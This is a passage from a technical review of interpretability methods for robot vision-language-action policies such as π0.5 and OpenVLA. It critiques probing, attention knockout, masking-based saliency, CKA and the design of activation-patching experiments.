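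Their progress probe at layer 0 failed this test. When they replaced the target noun in the instruction, for example "pear" with "apple", and kept the images and robot state the same, the probe's output barely changed. They conclude that it probably relies on vision alone. The architecture also helps explain the result, because layer 0 in the paper's notation holds the vectors that enter the first transformer layer, before the model has combined text and image information. With a linear probe on the average of those vectors, a new noun can only shift the prediction by the same small constant, whatever the camera shows.

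Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe at layer 10 on original and swapped instructions, labelling every frame with a swapped instruction as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the noun, but its R² on ordinary episodes was only 0.33. The no-progress label is an assumption, since moving towards the pear might also bring the robot closer to the apple. The probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the movement rather than progress.

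### Baselines from the policy's inputs

Information that the policy receives as input is likely to remain readable in its activations. If the robot's state includes the gripper's opening, a successful gripper probe may show only that the network has preserved that input. The same problem arises with an object's position while the robot is carrying it, because the object moves with the hand. Fitting the probe to the robot's state alone, then to the state and activations together, shows how much the activations add. If R² rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, they add little.

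Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, apply this idea to image embeddings, the vectors that represent the camera picture before the language model processes it. Reading the current scene from activations would prove little, because the policy has just received it. They therefore probed for the change in the scene,

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ,

where e is the average image embedding and K is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They recorded 400 LIBERO episodes, or 66,931 steps, and probed layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The best probe's test R² ranged from 0.09 for one step ahead on long tasks to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead on the object suite. Activations predicted the change better than the embeddings did in every suite and at every K. The middle layers generally worked best, and small nonlinear probes were never significantly better than linear ones.

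All 123 probes with a positive R² also passed a permutation test with 100 label shuffles. This result is weakened by the chronological data split, which may put parts of the same episode on both sides, and by the probes' use of the same recordings, which means they are not independent confirmations.

Molinari and colleagues say that the comparison with embeddings establishes a causal link, and conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. But they changed no activations, so the evidence is correlational. The result also has a simpler explanation. The activations contain information about the policy's next action, and the arm's movement changes the image. A probe could predict that change from the planned action even if OpenVLA had computed nothing about the action's consequences. A baseline that received both the embeddings and the executed action would test this.

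A baseline can also be too weak to be informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared a progress probe on activations with a linear probe on the raw observations. On episodes outside the training distribution, the activation probe reached an R² of 0.81, while the baseline had an R² of −2,628 and an average error of 11.97. Progress runs from 0 to 1, so always answering 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.25. The baseline generalised so badly that its score is weak evidence of what the observations contain.

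PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5's backbone was built, is a better comparison. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted the same kind of probe to both models and got an R² of 0.83 for π0.5 and 0.69 for PaliGemma. Training on robot data therefore made progress easier to decode, but most of the signal was already available in PaliGemma, which had never controlled a robot.

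### Predicting failure

Some applications need only a correlation. A monitor that stops the robot before it spills something is useful whether or not the policy itself relies on the signal. *Progress Probes P²* trains its probe on successful episodes and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. With an average successful length of μ steps, the alarm score at step t is

s = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

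If successful episodes take 100 steps on average, 0.4 of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe outputs 0.7 at that step, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the alarm sounds if the score exceeds a threshold.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained this monitor on 300 episodes from six tasks and tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). The monitor scored 0.91 on whole episodes, and 0.90 on tasks absent from the probe's training data. SAFE-MLP, a detector that also learns from failed episodes, scored 0.93 and 0.90. On a real arm, the probe's AUROC for individual moments averaged 0.78 across six tasks. It was below chance for pouring coffee beans, at 0.26, but each task's figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 rollouts.

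The schedule may account for part of this performance, because the score rises with time even if the probe's output is constant, and failed rollouts often last until the time limit. Replacing the probe with a constant would show how much the schedule contributes. The schedule probably doesn't explain everything, because the same formula reached only 0.61 with activations from Robometer, a model that estimates progress from robot videos.

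In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla predicted failure on LIBERO from π0.5's action expert. They trained probes to read the direction of the action and the state of the gripper, then summarised the probes' outputs over each episode. The confidence of the action-direction probes was the strongest predictor of failure. Summaries of attention were also predictive, while the gripper probes were weaker. Any probe may respond to unusual activations, so it is useful that they included probes trained on random labels as a baseline. They found that the real action-direction labels mattered.

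### Readable information that the policy may not use

Grant and colleagues probed several policies for a range of quantities. The probes scored high, but many of these scores have a simpler explanation that a baseline could test.

| Policy | Quantity | Score | Simpler explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, backbone | Type of prompt | 99.3% accuracy | The text is an input |
| π0.5, action expert | State | R² 0.45 | The robot's own state is an input |
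| OpenVLA-OFT | Task identity | 97.7–100% accuracy | The instruction or layout reveals the task |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Episode length | R² 0.87 | Some tasks take longer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Success | AUROC 0.97 | Some tasks fail more often |
| GR00T N1.5 | Task identity | 100% accuracy | The instruction or layout reveals the task |
| GR00T N1.5 | Success | 96.4% accuracy | Most rollouts succeed |

The last row shows how much a baseline can matter. GR00T N1.5 succeeds in 83.9 per cent of its unmodified rollouts, so a probe that always predicted success on such data would be right equally often.

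In π0.5, the probe almost perfectly separates the activations for different types of prompt, such as a correct instruction, an empty one and a negated one. Yet the robot behaves much the same when the instruction is negated, and π0.5 completed the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 episodes when instructed not to. The policy does need some text, since its success on LIBERO's goal suite fell to 5.8 per cent with an empty prompt.

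Grant and colleagues interpret the high probe accuracy as a sign that the policy's grounding is intact and that the fault lies later, in the action pathway. The probe result doesn't establish this, because a network can recognise the type of prompt without connecting the word "bowl" to the bowl in the picture. A probe for the named object's position, tested with new layouts and swapped names, would give better evidence of grounding.

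Probes can also suggest a division of labour between parts of a policy. In SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter VLA with a separate action expert, Grant and colleagues found that probes for the state of the scene reached 58 per cent of an oracle's R² on the expert's activations and 13 per cent on the backbone's. In π0.5, probes classified the goal with 76.4 per cent accuracy from the backbone and 62.6 per cent from the expert. These differences show where each quantity is easier to read, but interventions are needed to test whether the backbone determines the goal and the expert produces the actions to reach it.

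The language-sensitive progress probe has the same limitation. Its output changed when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the noun. But on a fruit-picking task, the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes where they swapped the fruit's name.

Researchers have combined probes with an intervention to study visual history, the several recent camera frames that some VLAs receive at each step. In three such policies from two architecture families, linear probes could read the past frames throughout the network, but almost none of that information went beyond what the current frame already showed. Swapping the history's activations between runs showed that the policies used history only when the current frame was heavily degraded. The two families then behaved differently, although their probe results had looked alike. Under the same occlusion, one relied on history more and the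 other less. Reinserting history did not repair the effects of the occlusion in the first family, but in the second it moved the predicted action towards the donor run's history.

### What removing a probe direction shows

A researcher may try to test use by deleting the direction that the probe reads. The projection

h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w

removes the component of h along w. The probe now returns b for every input, because w·h′ is always zero. Its accuracy collapses whatever the policy does with the information, so a collapse in the old probe's score is a fact about the formula and not about the policy.

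The projection may not even remove the information. Suppose one activation is g + n, where g is the gripper's opening and n is an independent signal, and a second activation is just n. The probe w = (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and recovers g exactly. Projecting out w leaves n + g/2 in both activations. The old probe then always returns zero, but a new probe can still estimate g. If n has a tenth of g's variance, the new probe's R² is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71. The researcher therefore needs to train a new probe after the projection and repeat the removal if that probe succeeds.

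Even complete removal matters only if it changes the policy's actions, which Grant and colleagues tested. Their ridge probes predicted the components of π0.5's action with an R² of 97 to 98 per cent. The projection reduced R² to about zero, as they note it must, so they also ran the policy with the projection applied, and the rollouts failed. They conclude that the network relies on the information in these directions.

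They give no success rate for this test, and a failed rollout could also result from general damage to the policy. A first comparison would be to remove the same number of random directions, but these may carry very little of the signal. A stronger one would remove other directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the probe's. Near the last layer, a probe for the action may largely recover the action expert's own linear output map. Removing its directions would then break almost any policy, so the failure would reveal little about how the policy had chosen its action.

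## Tracing attention between images, instruction and actions

A probe may detect the target's name at several token positions, but it doesn't show which of those positions the action tokens use. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so information from the cameras or the instruction must pass through attention to reach the action. A researcher can inspect the attention weights after a single forward pass, or block attention between chosen positions and measure how the action changes.

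### What an attention map records

An attention map shows how much weight the action tokens give to each image patch. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and most maps average over the heads. *WorldGuide* (2026), which adds a learned world model to a VLA, presents maps that peak where the gripper touches a tool, and offers them as an explanation of why the policy generalises to new scenes.

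Attention weights alone can't support that explanation, because they depend only on queries and keys. A patch contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, so a large weight on an uninformative value changes little. *ATA* (2026), which masks the camera image with an attention map, computes its maps without the value vectors. Later layers may also discard the information that the action tokens receive from a patch, or the action tokens may receive the same information from other positions. By the middle of the network, a patch's vector also contains information from outside the patch. In π0.5 this can include the instruction, so attention to image positions is not necessarily attention to visual information.

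Some tokens attract attention weight regardless of the task. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that groups of positions in π0.5 give roughly 28 to 45 per cent of their attention weight to the beginning-of-text token. Counting that token as language would exaggerate how much the policy attends to the instruction. Where to measure attention also depends on the architecture. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) measures it at the component that passes language to the actions, which is a cross-attention module in one model and a set of action queries in another.

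Shi and colleagues compared action-to-image attention with simulator masks of the robot and the target objects on LIBERO's long tasks. The robot and target objects received 63 per cent of the image attention in π0.5 and 59 per cent in OpenVLA. The most attended patch lay within their masks 63 per cent of the time in π0.5 and 96 per cent in OpenVLA. The intersection over union between the top tenth of patches and the masks was only 0.22 in π0.5 and 0.20 in OpenVLA.

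These figures need a baseline. If the robot and objects cover 40 per cent of the patches, even attention would put 40 per cent of its weight there. The overlap score also couldn't exceed 0.25, because the top tenth of patches can fill at most 10/40 of the region.

### Blocking a route

Attention knockout tests whether a route matters. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to find the layers at which information about a sentence's subject moves to the last position. The researcher chooses the receiving positions, such as the action tokens, and the source positions, such as the image patches. The modified attention is

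softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. M is −∞ for each blocked pair of positions and 0 elsewhere. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the blocked sources get no weight and the softmax redistributes it among the others.

Suppose an action token attends to an image patch, the word "apple" and the beginning-of-text token, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights in the second row below. Each value is a single number to keep the example small.

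| | Patch | "apple" | Start token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Weights, no block | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.397 |
| Weights, patch blocked | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.392 |
| Weights, word blocked | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.364 |

The patch has nearly three times the weight of the word, but blocking the patch changes the output by only 0.005, while blocking the word changes it by 0.033. In general, blocking a source with weight a and value v changes the output o by a(o − v)/(1 − a). Blocking a heavily weighted source therefore has almost no effect when its value is close to o.

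The output also depends on how attention to the patch is blocked. Setting the patch's weight to zero after the softmax, without redistributing that weight, gives an output of 0.131 instead of 0.392. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) replaces the stored keys and values with zeros. A zero key produces a score of 0, not −∞, so in this example the patch would keep a weight of 0.212 and the output would be 0.309.

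Researchers also have to choose which layers to block. If the action tokens can't attend to the image at layer 10, they may still do so at layer 11, and the residual stream preserves whatever information they received at layer 9. Blocking several neighbouring layers at once removes some of these other routes. *Dissecting Recall* blocks nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, while Shi and colleagues compare single layers with windows of three, five and seven. A block that starts too late has no effect because the information has already moved. In the language-switching study, masking only the late layers did nothing, while masking from the first layer onwards removed the trigger's influence.

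Finally, the researcher compares the outputs. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of video-language models, reports the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a change of −75 per cent. The same measure works for OpenVLA, which assigns probabilities to its action tokens. For π0.5, the researcher must either measure the distance between actions generated from matched noise or compare success rates over many rollouts.

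### Routes in π0.5 and OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues measured success rates over 200 LIBERO episodes per suite for each condition. Some blocks restricted the exchange between images and text while the backbone processed its input, and others restricted what the action tokens could read afterwards. The table gives the success rates in per cent for blocks applied across all layers.

| Blocked route | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
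|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5:** none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Images to action | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All text to action | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Instruction to action | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Start and newline tokens to action | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text, and all text to action | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
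| **OpenVLA:** none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Images to action | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Text to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Images to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In π0.5, the route from image positions to the action is essential, while the direct route from the instruction hardly matters. Shi and colleagues conclude that the dominant visual route limits the role of language. On the goal suite, however, the instruction most likely moves first to the image positions, where the action tokens pick it up. The policy keeps its full success rate on this suite when the action tokens can't read any text, but the rate falls to 11.5 per cent when images and text can't exchange information. This explanation also fits Grant and colleagues' finding that π0.5 almost always fails the suite with an empty prompt.

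In OpenVLA, the images come first and can't attend to the text that follows. The instruction can therefore reach the action only through text positions, and every rollout failed when those positions were blocked. But blocking them also removes the prompt template's fixed wording and any visual information the text positions had gathered. The failures therefore show that OpenVLA needs its text positions, but not which of their contents it needs. OpenVLA also reads the image positions directly, since blocking them lowered the success rate by between 31.5 and 58.5 percentage points.

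The difference between the two models comes partly from their attention masks, so researchers should check the mask before choosing what to block. They can also use the mask to test their code. Blocking OpenVLA's image positions from attending to the text should change nothing, because its mask already prevents this.

Shi and colleagues then moved the block through the layers. On the long tasks, blocking images from the action reduced π0.5's success to 4 per cent at the most vulnerable layer, while blocking text left success close to the baseline at every layer. In OpenVLA, blocking text reduced success to zero at several layers. They infer that π0.5 receives critical visual information through a narrow bottleneck, whereas OpenVLA spreads its dependence more widely. Removing all text everywhere lowered π0.5's success on these tasks by 54.5 points, yet no local text block reduced it much,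 presumably because the action tokens could compensate by reading the same content at other layers.

### Damage from the block itself

In π0.5, blocking attention between images and text reduces success on the long tasks to zero. Also blocking the action tokens from attending to the text raises success to 71.5 per cent, even though it removes more information. A knockout therefore seems to do more than remove information.

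A plausible explanation is that text vectors computed without access to the images are unlike those the action expert saw in training. Reading them would then disrupt the action, and the second block would prevent this by stopping the expert from reading them. The zero result therefore doesn't show that the long tasks require the exchange. With both blocks in place, the instruction can't influence the action, so π0.5 completes most of these long tasks from the images alone. This directly supports Wulff and Cangelosi's warning that LIBERO scenes can reveal the task.

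The beginning-of-text and newline tokens raise a similar problem. Blocking them lowered the score on the long tasks by 36 points, while blocking the whole instruction lowered it by only 7.5. The action tokens may depend on them to absorb surplus attention. If so, blocking them inflates the attention weights on all the other tokens. Anyone who reported only the "all text" condition could mistake this effect for reliance on language.

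A control block helps to separate the effect of losing specific information from general damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a language-model study, uses blocks on other kinds of connection in the same layers as controls. Shi and colleagues report that blocking the instruction lowers π0.5's score by an average of 1.3 points, while blocking the images lowers it by 95.9. But an instruction has perhaps a dozen tokens and two cameras supply 512, so the two blocks differ greatly in size. A fairer test of whether π0.5 depends on visual information about the mug would block the 40 patches that show it and compare the result with blocking several random sets of 40 other patches. Matching the sets by the attention they normally receive would be stricter still, since blocking a heavily attended patch redistributes more weight.

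Comparing the first predicted chunk before running full rollouts also helps. If the arm heads for the wrong object, the block has probably removed information about the target, while erratic commands probably mean it has damaged the policy. Success rates alone can't distinguish these failures, but rollouts are still needed to show whether the block affects the task.

### Editing the picture and the instruction

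Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the camera image with an estimated background colour, with black or with a mosaic, and averaged the drop in success over the four LIBERO suites. Covering the target object with the background colour lowered success by 76 points for π0.5, 60 for OpenVLA-OFT and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success more, by 69 points.

The conclusion depends on how the image is masked. Replacing the gripper with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 53 points, but painting it black lowered it by only 7. A black gripper still shows where the hand is, so π0.5 seems to need the gripper's position and outline much more than its surface appearance. Similarly, a black patch over the target doesn't remove all information about it, because the patch marks where the target was. X-VLA still succeeded in 94.2 per cent of episodes on the object suite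 even when the target was replaced by background, perhaps because it could infer the location from the rest of the scene.

Shi and colleagues also replaced object names in the instructions for seven of the long tasks. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced success from 75 to 30 per cent, and changing "book" to "mug" reduced it from 90 to 30. Changing "butter" to "milk" only reduced it from 100 to 90, and changing "white mug" to "red mug" raised it from 75 to 100. They interpret high success after an edit as a sign that the policy is still doing the original task, which assumes that the simulator still checks the original goal. If so, a fall in success doesn't show that the arm went to the newly named object, since it may simply have failed. The rates are all multiples of 5 per cent. If each comes from 20 attempts, the smaller changes amount to one or two episodes.

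### Comparing representations with CKA

*VLA-Trace* begins with a comparison that involves no intervention. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in a similar way. The researcher passes N inputs through both networks, or through two layers of one network, and collects the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean,

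CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one set of activations is rotated or uniformly rescaled, so X and Y can have different numbers of columns. With one column each, CKA is the squared correlation. Activations of −1, 0 and 1 compared with −1, 1 and 0 give 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

Shi and colleagues compared each policy at three stages: the pretrained vision-language model, the pretrained VLA and the version fine-tuned on the task. In π0.5, training on robot data changed the text representations most. In OpenVLA, it mainly changed the image representations and the combined image-text representations.

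They acknowledge that they did not include a baseline of random features or shuffled inputs. Without one, a high CKA score is hard to interpret, because CKA can be high by chance when the vectors are long and the inputs few. For two unrelated sets of N random vectors with d entries each, the expected score is about d/(d + N), which is 0.95 for 2,048 entries and 100 inputs. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions, so their chance score is lower, but measuring how much lower requires a baseline. CKA also doesn't measure influence on the action. Wulff and Cangelosi found that directional words in GR00T N1.7 had large estimated effects on the action with little change in representation.

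### Scoring image regions by their effect

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a map built from interventions instead of attention weights. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) measures how much the predicted action changes when a region of the image is blurred.

The method divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and randomly keeps or blurs each cell. It enlarges this mask to the size of the image, runs the policy on the result and records the squared difference from the original action. After N random masks, the score of region i is

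ISSᵢ = [1/(N(1 − p))] Σ (1 − mᵢ)‖â − a‖²,

where mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps the region and 0 if it blurs it, p is the probability of keeping it, a is the original action and â is the action under that mask. On average, the score equals the expected action error when region i is blurred and the other regions vary at random.

Suppose there are two regions, a mug and a wall, with p = 0.5 and each of the four possible masks used once. The squared error is 0 with nothing blurred, 0.9 with only the mug blurred, 0.1 with only the wall blurred and 1.0 with both blurred. The mug's score is (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95 and the wall's is (0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.55. The wall's score is high mainly because half of the masks that blur it also blur the mug. Subtracting the average error over all masks, 0.5, leaves 0.45 for the mug and 0.05 for the wall. Zhang and colleagues omit this subtraction because it doesn't change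 the ranking, but it would change the cosine similarity between two maps, which they use to measure how much a map changes.

They used 100 masks and p = 0.3, though the paper defines p in one place as the probability of keeping a cell and in another as the masking ratio. Computing one map took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal prediction. Blurring 256 patches one at a time in each of three camera images would take 768 passes instead of 100. They chose 100 masks because this setting gave the lowest action error in a sweep, in which 200 masks did worse. But averaging over more random masks should make the estimate more precise, so action error doesn't measure its precision. Repeating the estimate with new masks and comparing the maps would show how precise it is.

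The squared error also assumes the policy has one preferred action. If a robot can reach an apple from either side, blurring an irrelevant patch might switch the arm from one good reach to the other and give that patch a high score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. With a flow-matching policy, all the masked runs need the same starting noise.

To test the maps' fidelity, they altered the texture, shape or visibility of irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes, then correlated the change in each map with the change in the action. For the three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. The attention map comes from the last block of the image encoder, where patches attend only to each other and have no access to the instruction or the action, so the comparison doesn't show that ISS is better than a map of action-to-image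 attention. The test also favours ISS because ISS is calculated from changes in the action.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that fall on nuisance regions. Simulator masks mark these regions, which are everything in the image except the robot and the objects and surfaces involved in the task. If 290 of the top 1,000 pixels fall on nuisance regions such as the wall, the ratio is 0.29. A ratio above zero isn't always a fault, because nuisance regions include distractor objects. A policy that has to choose between an apple and a banana may need the banana's pixels to rule it out.

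Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio for π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which it had seen in training. The policy succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on the seen tasks and 24 per cent on the unseen ones. Across tasks and five random seeds, the ratio for the top 10 per cent of pixels correlated with success at −0.77, so the policy failed more often on tasks where it was more sensitive to irrelevant regions.

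This is weaker evidence about generalisation than it appears. The plot has 205 points, but they come from the same 41 tasks, many of which had identical success rates with every seed. With 41 independent points, the 95 per cent interval for such a correlation would run from about −0.87 to −0.61. The 10 per cent cutoff was also the best of five. More importantly, the analysis pools seen and unseen tasks, so a general difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. Small objects could too, because they are harder to grasp and leave more of the image to count as nuisance. A more direct test would correlate the ratio with success on only the 23 unseen tasks, adjusting for the nuisance area in each image.

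## Building pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

Activation patching replaces a signal with one from another run, rather than removing it as blocking attention or blurring part of an image does. The result therefore depends on how the two runs' inputs differ. Suppose the patched run's instruction is "pick up the apple" and the other run's is "pick up the banana", with the same pictures, robot state and noise. The patch can then transfer only the effects of the changed noun. If someone also moved a lamp between the two recordings, the patch could transfer the effects of the changed lighting too, and the patched action alone would not show which change mattered.

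### Making a pair

The researcher first names the factor that will differ between the two inputs and writes down what the policy should do for each of its values. "Which of two objects the instruction requests" is a usable factor because the policy should reach for a different object in each case, whereas "understanding of language" is too vague to give a definite prediction.

The next step is to change that factor alone. In an instruction, this can mean changing one word. If the factor is the layout of the objects, the new layout has to appear in every camera image, while the robot's starting state stays the same. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* used 13 pairs of household objects placed in front of a real robot arm. Each pair was recorded in two left-right arrangements, and each arrangement was combined with separate requests for each object.

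The token positions then have to line up. If each word is one token, "on" is at position 4 in "put the mug on the plate" and position 5 in "put the moka pot on the plate". Copying position 4 from the second run into the first would overwrite "on" with "pot", and every later position would be mismatched too. The simplest remedy is to choose object names with the same number of tokens. The tokenizer may split one word into several tokens, so the researcher has to check its output. Otherwise, the researcher can match positions by role, for example the last token of one object's name with the last token of the other's. When Grant and colleagues patch between runs with sequences of different lengths, they overwrite only the 50 action positions, which always correspond.

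Before patching anything, the researcher runs the policy on both inputs with several noise draws. The arm should go to the apple in one case and the banana in the other. The researcher should discard pairs that fail this check and report how many were discarded. If the policy followed both instructions in only 20 of 100 candidate pairs, the patching results describe how it works when it follows instructions, which may not be its usual behavior.

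Finally, researchers should test each pair in both directions, with each input serving once as donor and once as recipient. Suppose a patch only disrupts the policy, and the disrupted policy always reaches for the object on the right. If the apple is on the left and the banana is on the right, patching activations from the banana run into the apple run appears to work perfectly (E = 1), while the reverse patch appears to do nothing (E = 0). A researcher who tested only the first direction would report a complete transfer. The average of 0.5 would wrongly suggest a partial transfer, so the two directions are worth reporting separately.

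### Requested object, layout and target location

Two inputs that differ in one word can still produce activations that differ in several ways. Once the network has combined "banana" with the picture, the two runs differ in both the requested object and the place to reach for. If a patch sends the arm to the banana on the right, it may have transferred either the object ("banana") or the location ("right").

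*Causal Analysis* separates these possibilities with a small causal model of the task. The visual variable V is the layout, a function from objects to locations. With the apple on the left and the banana on the right, V(apple) = left and V(banana) = right. The semantic variable S is the requested object. The geometric variable G is the target location,

G = V(S),

and the arm reaches for G.

To predict the effect of a patch, the model runs on the recipient's input with one variable set to the donor's value. If V and S are the recipient's values and V′ and S′ the donor's, the predicted reaches are:

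- V′(S) if the patch transfers the layout: the arm goes to where the recipient's object is in the donor's scene.
- V(S′) if it transfers the requested object: the arm goes to where the donor's object is in the recipient's scene.
- V′(S′) if it transfers the target location: the arm goes where the donor run went.

In the following example, the recipient always has the apple on the left, the banana on the right and a request for the apple, so without a patch the arm reaches left. In comparison A, the donor has the two fruits swapped and a request for the banana, so its arm also reaches left. Transferring the donor's layout puts the recipient's apple on the right, and the arm reaches right. Transferring the donor's request makes the banana the target, so the arm also reaches right. Transferring the donor's target location leaves the arm reaching left, because the target is on the left in both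 inputs.

Comparison B changes only the instruction. The layouts are identical, so transferring V has no effect, but transferring either "banana" or "right" sends the arm right. Comparison C changes only the layout. The apple is the requested object in both runs, so transferring S has no effect, but transferring either the donor's layout or its target location sends the arm right.

| | A: both changed | B: instruction changed | C: layout changed |
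|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's layout | Apple right, banana left | Apple left, banana right | Apple right, banana left |
| Donor's request | Banana | Banana | Apple |
| Recipient's reach, no patch | Left | Left | Left |
| Donor's reach, no patch | Left | Right | Right |
| Reach if the patch transfers V | Right | Left | Right |
| Reach if the patch transfers S | Right | Right | Left |
| Reach if the patch transfers G | Left | Right | Right |

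The variable can be identified only by comparing all three columns. In each column, two of the three variables predict a reach to the right, and a reach to the left could also mean that the patch transferred nothing. A site matches S if it redirects the arm only in A and B, V if only in A and C, and G if only in B and C.

If a patch transfers both the layout and the requested object, the later layers can combine them into V′(S′), which is also the prediction for G. Patching every token position therefore can't show whether the patched activations contained the target location or only the layout and object needed to compute it. Patching the image tokens and the noun separately can distinguish these cases. If a patch sends the arm right in all three comparisons, general disruption is a likely explanation, because no combination of V, S and G predicts that result for a single recipient. Averages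 are harder to interpret, because a site that transfers V in some runs and S in others would also have a positive average in all three comparisons.

The four inputs for each object pair (two layouts, each with two requests) can be paired in six ways, and each comparison uses two of them. Thirteen object pairs give 26 input pairs per comparison, or 52 when each pair is used in both directions. Comparisons A, B and C together give 156. In A, the donor run can't also serve as the reference run for E, because the robot reaches for the same place in the donor and recipient runs.

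The design includes two checks on the code. Patching the image tokens in B, where the pictures are identical, or the instruction tokens in C, where the instructions are identical, must leave the action unchanged if the patch is applied before the first transformer layer. If the action changes, the noise, the state or the token positions don't match.

Swapping two objects between two locations can't show how finely a site encodes position. The expected results are the same whether the site encodes "the left one" or coordinates in centimetres. Adding a third location, or moving both objects 10 cm without swapping them, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

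### Changes to the instruction

Rewriting an instruction is easier than rearranging a scene, and it works on recorded data. Wulff and Cangelosi applied five changes to recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks. Grant and colleagues ran whole episodes with either the correct prompt or one of five altered prompts. The table lists the altered prompts from both studies and how a policy that follows the instruction would respond to each.

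| Change | Used by | Example | Response if the policy follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Wulff and Cangelosi | "mug" → "cup" | Same action |
| Hypernym (a broader term) | Wulff and Cangelosi | "apple" → "fruit" | Same action, if the scene has one fruit |
| Reversed direction | Wulff and Cangelosi | "left plate" → "right plate" | The other plate |
| Absent object | Wulff and Cangelosi | "mug" → "umbrella" | Undefined |
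| Object swap | Grant and colleagues | Another object's name | The other object, if present |
| Null prompt (empty) | Both | No text | Undefined |
| Negation | Grant and colleagues | "Don't pick up" the object | Anything except the named task |
| Motor instruction | Grant and colleagues | "Move slowly" | Slower movement, but no task named |
| Temporal switch | Grant and colleagues | New prompt partway through | The old task, then the new one |

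Reversed directions and object swaps make the best donors, because the altered instruction still specifies a definite task. Synonyms are useful controls, since a policy that reacts to a synonym as strongly as to the name of a different object is probably responding to the wording rather than the meaning. With the temporal switch, both versions of the episode are identical until the change, so the robot's state matches exactly at that point.

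Negation and motor instructions are weaker tests. π0.5 tends to complete tasks it is told not to do, but this doesn't show that it ignores the whole sentence. Given "don't pick up the mug", a policy that responded to nouns but ignored "don't" would behave the same way.

Wulff and Cangelosi ranked their changes by severity, expecting almost no effect from synonyms, a larger one from hypernyms, and large effects from reversed directions and absent objects. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the synonyms and hypernyms, which the researchers checked against the lexical databases ConceptNet and WordNet. Some of the replacements are still doubtful. "Stove" can become "kiln" or "boiler", and "drawer" can become "cabinet", which is itself an object in these tasks. A model that reacts strongly to such a "synonym" might be behaving correctly.

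The researchers excluded samples to which a change didn't apply, such as instructions without a direction to reverse. The rule is sensible, but the directional results therefore come from a subset of only ten tasks, whereas an empty string can replace the instruction in all of them. A difference in results between the two kinds of change could partly be due to the difference in tasks. Comparing them only on instructions that allow both would remove this problem.

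### Success with an empty prompt

The null (empty) prompt is a common first test because it needs no new wording or scene. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Grant and colleagues measured on the four LIBERO suites. Each cell shows the rate with the null prompt, then with the correct one.

| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 episodes per suite | 6.0 / 90.0 | 62.0 / 88.0 | 22.0 / 92.0 | – |
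| π0.5, 500 episodes per suite | 5.8 / 92.6 | 55.0 / 91.0 | 31.6 / 91.0 | 56.6 / 86.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.0 / 98.0 | 58.0 / 92.0 | 96.0 / 100.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 10.0 / 94.0 | 48.0 / 98.0 | 60.0 / 100.0 | 28.0 / 87.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 / 97.0 | – | 70.0 / 93.0 | 67.0 / 83.0 |
| SmolVLA | – | – | 0.0 / 89.2 | – |

The larger π0.5 experiment repeated each of the ten tasks 50 times from a single starting state. Its 500 episodes therefore cover only ten starting states per suite, which makes its results less precise than results from 500 different starting states would be.

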